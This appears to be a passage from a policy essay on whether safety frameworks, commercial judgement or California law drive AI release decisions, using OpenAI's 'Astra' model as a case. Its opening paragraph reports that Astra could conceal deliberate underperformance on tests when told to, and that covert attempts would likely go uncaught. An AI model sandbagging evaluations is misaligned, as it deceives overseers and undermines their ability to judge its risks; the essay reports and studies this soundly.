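However, the framework left the most important decision open. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain after safeguards, so another company could have followed it and delayed Astra's release. It also lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Before the release, OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance on tests when told to do so. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably", but it also said that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and less likely to break safety rules.

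Another possible explanation is that companies make these decisions on commercial and security grounds, then record them in their frameworks. This fits OpenAI's pauses after incidents, Anthropic's cyber restrictions and the training delay, none of which the frameworks clearly required. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Companies have also adjusted rules to suit their practice. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It gave the sensible reason that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

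The Astra designation also fits this explanation, though less well. Calling a model Critical brings extra costs and scrutiny, but it also advertises the model's power to customers who want it for defence. After the Hugging Face attack, even a company concerned only with its reputation would have had good reason to be cautious.

A second rival explanation is that the law shapes decisions through disclosure, even when nobody cites it. A company that must publish its assessments and follow its own framework has a reason to run tests it can defend in public. For example, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex may have contributed to OpenAI's decision in September to extend its misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra, but the Hugging Face attack is a more obvious cause. Companies also published system cards long before SB 53 required any report.

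Anthropic's statement about its research threshold shows that legal disclosure can matter, but it appeared in a securities filing. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, and they care about risks to the business whether or not 50 people might die. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework also doesn't depend on the number of victims. So even if the law influences decisions about models, its definition of severe harm may have little effect on them.

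All three explanations are probably partly true. The frameworks determined what OpenAI and Anthropic tested for and what they called the results. The companies' own judgement seems to have mattered more in deciding when to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. The public record shows that the law has influenced what companies publish, but it contains no clear case in which the law changed a release.

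### What would separate the explanations

The most informative case would be one in which a framework clearly forbids a developer to release a finished, valuable model while rivals are selling something similar. If the company held the model back for months, the framework would have determined the decision. If it loosened the threshold or the standard for safeguards shortly before release, commercial judgement would be the better explanation. The Astra case doesn't settle this, because the delay lasted weeks and ended with a finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

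Internal records could establish what some past decisions rested on. OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report that informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on Astra. The dates of the report's drafts would show whether the company set the release date before or after it judged the safeguards. A record of the recommendations that leadership rejected would be even more useful.

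Researchers could look for the law's influence in how a company handles dangers that meet California's definition but not its own. If a developer began testing whether its models help trained chemists with nerve agents, or delayed a release over an attack with 60 likely victims, the statute would explain the decision more easily than the company's voluntary framework. If Congress overrode the state laws, researchers could also check whether companies dropped any tests or published less.

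OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The evaluators could learn whether a safeguard was working before a release or only afterwards. To find out why the leadership approved the release, they would also need the records of that decision, which California might obtain first through its lawsuit.
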